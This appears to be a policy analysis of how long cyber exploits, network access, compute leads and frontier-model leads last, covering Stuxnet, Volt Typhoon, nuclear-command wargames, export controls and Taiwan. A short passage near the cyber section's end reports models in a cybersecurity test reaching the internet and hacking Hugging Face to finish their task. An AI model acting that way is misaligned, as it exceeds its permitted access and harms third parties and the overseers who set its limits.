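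### Applying the five tests

The five tests give different results for an exploit, for access to a network and for the ability to find new exploits. The table entries are judgements that assume a government with good AI.

| Test | One exploit | Access to a network | Ability to find exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does it fade? | Over years in the older data, probably faster now | Suddenly, if the target finds the intruder | Gradually, as rivals' tools improve |
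| Does it give power over a rival? | Usually little | Potentially a lot, if the system is vital | Only through the exploits it supplies |
| Does using it lock in a gain? | Theft can, but disruption rarely does | Theft can, but disruption rarely does | No |
| Can rivals see it? | No | Not if it is to last | Partly |
| Can its holder renew it? | Yes, increasingly cheaply | Often slowly | Yes, with continued investment |

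Theft is the main way to turn a short-lived exploit into a lasting gain. If a spy copies the weights of a rival's unreleased model, the spy still has them after the rival repairs the flaw. A government that knows how to reach such a model therefore has good reason to act early, even in peacetime, and to do so quietly, since it may want to return for the next model.

Secrecy makes exploits hard to bargain over, since neither government could prove that it had given up its last one. But a rival is unlikely to launch a preventive attack over an exploit it does not know exists.

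Access to a vital military network is the most worrying of the three. A government may have spent years getting into a rival's command system, and if the rival threw it out, a new exploit would not get it back in quickly. If the rival began using AI to search its networks during a crisis, the government might have only days to use its access. It would then have to choose between attacking and losing an advantage it had counted on for a war it already feared was coming.

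## Have cyber operations led to wider conflict?

Governments have had secret access to one another's important systems for years, and no publicly known cyberattack has started a war. The known cases are a biased sample, though, because some victims never notice an attack and others keep quiet about it.

### Stuxnet

Most experts believe that the United States and Israel wrote Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, although neither government has admitted it. A Belarusian security company discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread to computers far from Iran. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, far more than before the attack.

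Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with force. Hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to the Iranian government flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. In August 2012 a virus that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Stuxnet was probably one motive for these attacks, but Iran was also angry about new sanctions.

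The journalist David Sanger reports in *Confront and Conceal* (2012) that American officials wanted the worm partly to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Natanz. If so, Stuxnet was a substitute for an air strike. Israel and the United States did bomb Natanz in 2025, but Iran had long since made up the lost time, so it is hard to argue that the worm led to the bombing.

### The attack on Viasat

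About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the American company Viasat's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's army used. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had relied mainly on other lines.

The damage spread beyond Ukraine, and a German company lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines. Germany is a NATO member, but neither it nor its allies treated this as a reason to fight. Western governments publicly blamed Russia in May.

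Russia had evidently prepared the attack and saved it for when it would help most. But its army was already at the border, and there is no sign that the hackers' access influenced the decision to invade.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water systems, including some on Guam, where the United States has important military bases. In February 2024 American agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* says that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Once inside, it did little besides explore and repeatedly steal up-to-date passwords, whereas spies usually look for information to take. China denies responsibility.

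This case helps test whether governments attack when they are about to lose their access. The United States and its allies exposed the group in May 2023 and began helping victims remove it. China could expect to lose much of its access, but did not use it to cause a blackout or shut down a port.

After a US crackdown, the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon found new ways into its targets' networks. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group has infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks through hacked devices that it rapidly replaces.

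China's restraint fits Axelrod and Iliev's model. An attack in peacetime would have gained China little and invited retaliation, so the risk of losing its access was no reason to attack. China might decide differently during a war scare over Taiwan. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the hackers seem to be preparing for a conflict over the island.

### Cyberattacks alongside air strikes

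The United States has recently become more open about using cyberattacks in military operations. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command had supported the June 2025 strikes on Iran, according to DefenseScoop (2025). After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump said that Caracas had lost electricity "due to a certain expertise that we have", according to Lawfare.

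In the transcript published by Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine calls Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers" in the February 2026 attack on Iran and says they disrupted Iran's communications and sensors. Trump gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, and the main attack began less than ten hours later. Caine says the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning.

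In all these operations, cyberattacks supported decisions to use force that leaders seem to have made for other reasons. Access to Iran's networks may still have influenced the decision about Iran by making the operation look safer. Nobody outside the government can tell how much it mattered, and Caine had a reason to praise his own forces.

Former officials told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected Cyber Command to save some important capabilities for specific moments later in the war. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* leaves open whether cyberattacks are useful mainly for enabling a first strike or can also help sustain a campaign. If cyberattacks work best at the start of a war, a government that expects one has a reason to start it at a time it chooses.

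Iran retaliated through cyberspace as well as with missiles and drones. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) cites reports from at least 12 American states of attacks on water systems in July, some of which caused a loss of pressure. In August, The Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. These attacks widened the effects of a war that had already begun.

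### Why not use a secret capability as a threat?

A government can deter a rival by parading its tanks, but if it proves that it has secret access to a network, it risks losing that access. If it says nothing, the rival has no reason to be more careful.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study this trade-off for all military capabilities that depend on secrecy. They find that governments are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the rival might be unable to counter it. A hacker's access to a particular command system is therefore a poor candidate for revealing, since it may have taken years to obtain and the rival can close it after learning where to look. A government could more safely reveal its general ability to break into networks.

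According to Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), the United States seems to have revealed in June 2019 that it had planted malware in Russia's electrical grid as a deterrent. Revealing the malware makes sense if the United States had other ways in, or thought that Russia would struggle to find it.

A capability that its holder can't reveal can make a peaceful deal harder to reach. Suppose two states think they are equally strong and have agreed to split a stake worth 1 evenly. War would do 0.15 worth of damage to each. One state then secretly gains access to the other's command system, which raises its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. Fighting is now worth 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 to that state, more than the 0.5 it gets from the deal.

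If the rival knew this, it should offer better terms, because fighting would be worth only 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 to it. But it could then remove the intruders, and the two states would be equally strong again. So the access can help the state that has it win a war but not get a better deal.

In this example, war becomes attractive only if the access adds more than 15 percentage points to the holder's chance of winning. Few intrusions add that much. War is more likely if the access would also reduce the holder's losses, such as by preventing a nuclear power from retaliating.

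### Do cyberattacks calm crises or inflame them?

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyberattacks are poor tools of escalation. A serious attack takes a long time to prepare, may not work when the government needs it, and usually does limited damage. Secrecy also helps prevent escalation, because a victim that can plausibly avoid naming the attacker has time to calm down and is under less pressure to respond. An intruder who breaks something may also lose a valuable source of intelligence.

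Leaders sometimes choose cyberattacks to avoid a larger fight. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone and attacked shipping in the Persian Gulf, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* describes a similar pattern in survey experiments. Participants had many options for responding to a military crisis, and those who chose cyberattacks were usually trying to de-escalate.

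*Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which Americans read about a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on their country. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one, even when the damage was the same.

This suggests that people care about the means of an attack as well as its effects, so a cyberattack may not lead to escalation where a bomb would. But the respondents were ordinary citizens considering a hypothetical attack. A president would have secret intelligence, and might worry that a cyberattack was the start of something worse.

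That worry is central to the opposing view. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, quoted in Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's work on wargames, describe a "cyber commitment problem", in which a state that can temporarily disable a rival's weapons may feel it has to follow up with a military attack before the "fleeting advantage" is gone. Schneider (2026) adds that the danger depends on how the rival has built its network. If all its nuclear orders pass through a few central points, an attack on those points could disable a great deal at once, which can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

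The two sides agree more than it first appears. The Lonergans make an exception for threats to nuclear command systems, which they think could cause unintended escalation. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability (2020)* argues that the effect of cyber capabilities depends on the geopolitical situation. In calm times, they can relieve pressure by letting governments compete without fighting. In an acute crisis, their secrecy and potential for surprise could make them a tempting way to start a war.

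US Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than in 2024, its commander told the Senate Armed Services Committee at the hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026). Even if many were defensive, the number suggests that cyber operations are now routine and rarely lead to wider conflict. But very few can have involved a rival's nuclear command system during a war scare, so the peacetime record is weak evidence about a crisis between nuclear powers.

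### A wargame about nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a simulation of such a crisis with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

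The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period. They told some teams that the neighbour had a similar exploit against them. Some teams received both the exploit and this warning, and some received neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
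|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

Teams that feared for their own command systems did not rush to launch before they lost the ability. Many players on these teams said the vulnerability made them more cautious because they were not sure their weapons would work. But some planned to let lower-ranking commanders or automated systems launch nuclear weapons, which would make an accidental war more likely.

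The exploit encouraged more aggressive plans. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four of those plans included hacking the command system. Nineteen combined the hacking with other attacks, such as air strikes. Players also seem to have been overconfident, since more than 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans.

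Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why all of them had the exploit. If about half of all teams had it and it made no difference, the probability that all ten would have it is roughly 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%.

It is less clear whether the teams acted because the exploit might expire. Every team with an exploit was told that nobody knew how long it would last, so the researchers could not compare a perishable exploit with a durable one. Despite the warning, more than half of these teams held the exploit back in the milder crisis, and many said they were saving it. The severity of the crisis clearly affected their choice. A better test of perishability would be to tell some teams that their access would last for years and others that it would end tomorrow.

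The researchers made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, to test whether it would matter in the worst case. No opponent responded to the teams' moves, and only about 16% of the players said they had nuclear expertise. Real leaders might trust such an exploit less, especially if their own lives depended on it.

### Red Kraken

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a smaller exercise, in which an AI agent played China. The organisers trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. On 21 July 2026, the agent played against a bipartisan group from two committees of the House of Representatives. The scenario was set in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan.

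Both sides divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It then attacked logistics software and IT suppliers, and finally the data that shipping companies use to make decisions.

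A few days of disruption could matter a great deal if the United States were trying to send troops and ammunition across the Pacific. The same disruption would be much less useful to China in peacetime, so China would have good reason to save its access for the start of a war. American leaders would also have to work out whether the disruption was a warning or the beginning of an attack.

The exercise is weak evidence that the AI agent was a brilliant strategist. The Americans placed their tokens first, so the agent could see which targets were weakly defended. If each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on every target, an attacker could win five targets by putting six tokens on each, and finding that strategy would not require AI. The exercise also began in the middle of a crisis, so it provides little evidence about whether cyberattacks would cause one.

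### What might AI agents change?

AI seems most likely to weaken the Lonergans' point about slow preparation. The criminal campaign that Ezra and Zhang describe broke into its first victim within hours, but it attacked easy targets. Hackers must learn how a well-protected command system works before they can disable it, and AI cannot study a network it has not yet reached. Attacks on ordinary businesses may become very fast well before attacks on nuclear forces do.

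The damage may not stay limited either, because AI agents could disrupt many ports, power companies and hospitals at the same time. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told the Senate committee that AI is already making attacks too fast and numerous for defenders to handle comfortably. In separate written testimony, Sutton (2026) said that "first movers" in adopting AI would gain an advantage over "fast followers". She was discussing technology adoption rather than war, and she had a budget to defend, but officials who believe that small delays put them at a disadvantage may be less patient in a crisis.

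Speed could also remove the time to think that has helped keep past incidents small. If each side lets AI agents respond automatically, an exchange could grow before any senior leader hears about it. The secrecy that can give leaders time to cool down would not help if they were not making the decisions.

Other findings should hold up better. Kreps and Schneider compared attacks with the same effects, so faster hacking would not by itself make the public more willing to retaliate with force, though a cyberattack that killed many people could. Doubts about whether an exploit will work should also persist for nuclear command systems, because nobody can rehearse an attack on the real network without risking discovery. The players' overconfidence may get worse. They invented an exploit that nobody had given them, and leaders who have watched AI break into one system after another may assume that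 it can break into anything.

AI agents might also break into a rival's systems without orders. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models in a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to complete their task. A government that found a foreign AI agent in its military network during a crisis would struggle to tell whether it was there by accident or to prepare an attack, and the rival government might not know which it was either.

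## How long does a lead in computing power last?

A lead in computing power does not disappear overnight, as the advantage from a software exploit can when the flaw is patched. A country can be ahead in its stock of installed chips, in the number of new chips it gets each year, or in its capacity to make them, and these leads fade at very different speeds.

### The stock of chips

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make another 23 million in 2026.

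The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown a little more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that pace continues, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, and a country that stopped buying chips would then lose half its share of the world total every nine months. If a tenth of its chips also broke down each year, its share would halve only slightly faster, every eight months.

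Existing chips are therefore a very perishable advantage, but the United States keeps buying new ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that figure excludes smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

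The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for Chinese systems are lower bounds, because China's computing infrastructure is opaque and the data cover only verified systems. The American lead may therefore be smaller than seven to one, but China would need to be hiding around ten million H100-equivalents to match the United States.

### China's capacity to make chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026.

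| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Peak speed of one chip (Ascend 950 and B300), in quadrillion low-precision operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |

Huawei will thus produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The real gap may be wider, because Huawei's software is much less mature. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's in how fast they move data to and from memory, which often matters more than raw speed when running a finished model. If the Ascend 950 sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it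 may match Nvidia's B300 on this measure per dollar.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Without foreign memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it does now, while Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million.

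Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, so the memory bottleneck should ease. But Huawei would then be limited by chip production, because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI does not expect China to build its own until after 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

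The lead in chipmaking is not obviously fading this decade. Nvidia's advantage per chip should grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold by next year. Huawei hopes to get around its lithography problem by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

### What export controls change

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It also restricts the equipment for making them, which may matter more in the long run. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that chip controls limit what China can acquire today, while equipment controls limit what it can produce for years.

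The United States loosened its controls on chip sales to China and then tightened them within a year. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale to China. The American government takes a quarter of the proceeds. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a new rule. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the rule stops Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres, requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

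Smugglers have moved many chips past the controls. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Beijing has its own reasons to limit imports of American chips. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had let in some but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips have roughly two thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. If Chinese leaders thought they were about to lose a decisive race, they would presumably let the chips in.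 They seem to care more about making Chinese companies buy domestic chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60% this year, to $12 billion.

Rhodium Group compares two American policies. Under one, the United States sells China access to its chips through American cloud companies. Under the other, it enforces strict controls and stops selling H200s. The ratios below compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the last column, a sevenfold ratio counts as a lead of six, because a ratio of one means equality, and the rate of decline is assumed to be steady.

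| American policy | Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 | Half-life of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access | Grows slowly | 7 | 5 | 5 years |
| Sell access | Grows quickly | 7 | 3 | 2 years |
| Strict controls | Grows slowly | 12 | 17 | None, the lead grows |
| Strict controls | Grows quickly | 12 | 5 | 2 years |

By 2030, China's own chip production makes at least as much difference to the lead as American policy does. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests that this production is more likely to grow slowly. Rhodium Group expects American policy to fall between the two policy scenarios, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree with one another.

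### Doing more with fewer chips

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose that a leader trains a new model and its rival has only a tenth as much compute. If the rival gets the same improvements in algorithms, it can match that model after

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

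without buying a single chip. A 25-fold shortfall, which is roughly the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's, would take 1.8 years. Each doubling of the leader's advantage in compute buys it less than five more months.

But the leader can use the better algorithms too. After 1.3 years it will still have ten times as much compute as its rival, and it will have trained a new model that the rival needs another 1.3 years to match. So a constant tenfold advantage means a constant delay. The delay is shorter if both sides are also adding chips. If each side's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows 6 × 2.5 = 15-fold a year, and the rival is only about ten months behind.

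A rival with less compute may not get the full benefit of every new algorithm. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many algorithms help more in larger training runs. In one example with invented numbers, a method barely helps a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If the rival gained only fourfold a year while the leader gained sixfold, it would need 1.7 years to match the leader's current model and would fall further behind each year.

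The cost of using AI is falling even faster than the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

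In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. About 32,000 H100 chips could do that much work in 90 days if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and China has far more chips than that. But Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may need more, as a reader points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

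Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find better algorithms, since they have to test many ideas before one works. Companies need it to run their models for customers, as would a government that wanted to deploy a million AI agents. A country with a tenth of the chips might train a comparable model but could still run only a tenth as many experiments and agents.

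How much the delay matters depends on what a government wants to do with AI. A model that can hack poorly defended factories is dangerous as soon as a government has it, even if a rival has a better one. For uses like this, a tenfold lead in compute may give an advantage of only a year or so. But breaking into networks that the leader's own AI defends requires keeping up with the leader, so having less compute would remain a disadvantage.

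### Taiwan

Much of the American lead depends on Taiwan, which China claims. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Stanford HAI finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American data centres.

This could give Beijing a reason to attack if controls were causing it to fall further behind, much as the oil embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline in 1941. Beijing could have this reason even if it didn't expect to capture the factories. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, argues that a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry, and that China would struggle to get TSMC's engineers to cooperate. But a war would disrupt China's own chip factories less, so China might lose less than the United States. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that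 the United States will be much more vulnerable if China stops depending on Taiwan well before the United States does. Both arguments are about incentives, and neither is evidence that Chinese leaders think this way.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that AI has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China wanted unification long before large language models existed, and Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to it. The article also points to a ban Chinese regulators are considering, which would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign factories, including TSMC's, for advanced chips. The ban would be odd if Beijing wanted Taiwan for its chip factories, but it would also leave China with less to lose if a war destroyed them.

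Both countries still have strong reasons to avoid a war. Nvidia's newest system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. Epoch AI researchers traced chips through both economies and estimated that China's is 2.7 times as exposed to a supply disruption as America's. So a war might damage American AI more than Chinese AI while doing more harm to the Chinese economy as a whole.

Destroying TSMC's factories would cut off the supply of new chips but leave existing chips in place. Adding Nvidia's 2026 output to Stanford HAI's count gives a world total of about 40 million H100-equivalents. If 72% of these are in the United States and 10% in China, the gap is about 25 million. If nobody could get chips from Taiwan, the United States added none from elsewhere, and China made 1 million H100-equivalents a year, China would need about 25 years to catch up. At the production rate in Epoch AI's optimistic forecast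 for 2030, it would need about two years.

If Beijing cared only about its position in AI, it would therefore do better to wait until it could make many more chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment delay that increase. They are less likely to hurry Beijing into an attack than the comparison with 1941 suggests, unless its leaders stop believing China can catch up on its own.

China could have a window of opportunity later if its chip factories are ready before America's. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, new American factories are unlikely to make a meaningful difference in time, partly because of shortages of workers and water. Beijing might then have a few years in which losing Taiwan's factories would badly hurt American AI but do much less harm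 to China's.

China also has milder ways to pressure American chipmakers. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that more than 5% of their equipment and materials come from China, and that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. Withholding these would encourage the United States to find other suppliers, as Japan did after 2010.

### When the leader keeps renewing its lead

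A lead in compute largely passes the visibility test. Analysts can estimate chip sales and imports from company and customs records, even if they miss some smuggled chips. So an American president who wanted to reassure China could offer it H200s, and a Chinese leader could see whether the chips arrived.

Compute gives a country less direct power over a rival, because the country must first turn it into something else. A country can also run its chips at full capacity every day without starting a war, and attacking a rival does not make the chips last any longer.

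The United States can also renew its lead, and has been doing so every quarter. Without new chips the lead would fade within a year, but American companies can buy from the best chip factories in the world. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, however. The chips are also expensive, and American companies will keep buying them on this scale only while they can pay. They can better afford to than their Chinese rivals. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

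Suppose Rhodium Group's faster scenarios came true anyway, and the lead had a half-life of two years. In the worked example of preventive war, a state preferred war if its edge had a half-life of less than 5.5 years, but that edge added 20 percentage points to its chance of winning. With a two-year half-life, the lead in compute would have to add at least seven points for the state to prefer war. It might conceivably do so in a conventional war. Between nuclear powers, war would probably be too destructive for any rate of decline to justify it, unless one side feared for its survival.

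The United States also has much less drastic ways to slow the decline than attacking. It can stop selling H200s, catch more smugglers, and persuade its allies to sell China less equipment. As long as such measures work, a fading advantage in compute is more likely to result in tighter export controls than in an attack. A leader would feel more pressure to strike if it expected to be unable to renew its lead, for example because investors were pulling out or Taiwan was about to fall.

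The lead could also become a window of opportunity if AI systems were about to start building their own successors. Rhodium Group describes a view, held by Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls, that the United States has only a limited time to use its compute lead as that point approaches, perhaps within months. Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang and others think that self-improving AI would be just another step in the technology's normal development, and that tighter controls would only speed up China's push for self-reliance. If the first group is right, the United States needs its lead to last only until AI can improve itself without human help, so Huawei's output in 2030 may not matter very much.

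## How long do unreleased models, secret methods and research talent stay ahead?

The United States is years ahead of China in computing power but only months ahead in AI models. Analysts measure the lead in models as a frontier gap, the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and a rival matching it. On 3 December 2026, the best model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An American model had reached the same score 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

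### How analysts measure the gap

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed model is available only through a service its developer controls. The best American models are closed, and *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, though a rough one because some American companies also release weights. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

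Raschka measures an open model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high on a common scale. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open model, and it will shrink when somebody does. Several flagship open models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

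Epoch AI smooths out these jumps by averaging the daily gap from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which gives four months. Because the scores are uncertain, its researchers recalculate them many times from random samples of the test results. They count an open model as having caught up if it outscores the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If they instead require the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average gap rises to six months.

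The gap also depends on the skill being measured. In Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model at hacking is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score it at 160, between OpenAI models from March (157) and April (162), but warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 70 short hacking tasks, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the second result as weaker evidence because there were fewer simulated networks than tasks. The US government's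 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open one can do a task of about seven hours.

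Developers may also tune their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a larger gap on benchmarks with secret questions than on those with public ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
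| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

A government choosing a model for its spies or army cares about performance on unpublished problems, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

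### Is the gap shrinking?

AISI finds that the gap between open and closed models is shrinking, at least in hacking. Open models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models, while those it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind. If the midpoint of the range kept falling at the same rate, the gap would halve about every two years. But the two ranges overlap, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that the best closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI finds that the gap in general ability averaged three months until October 2025 and has widened slightly since.

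Trend lines have been a poor guide to the gap between open and closed models. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended one that had the gap reaching zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured it at 93 days on that date. Interconnects, a newsletter, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks.

This resembles the lead in computing power. Each American model loses its lead within months, but American companies keep replacing it with newer models, so the overall American lead is not clearly shrinking.

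### What public scores miss

A company can use a model privately for weeks or months before releasing it. If both sides do this, the true gap is

true gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay,

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose that the public gap is three months, the leader waits three months before each release and the follower waits two weeks. The leader is then really five and a half months ahead.

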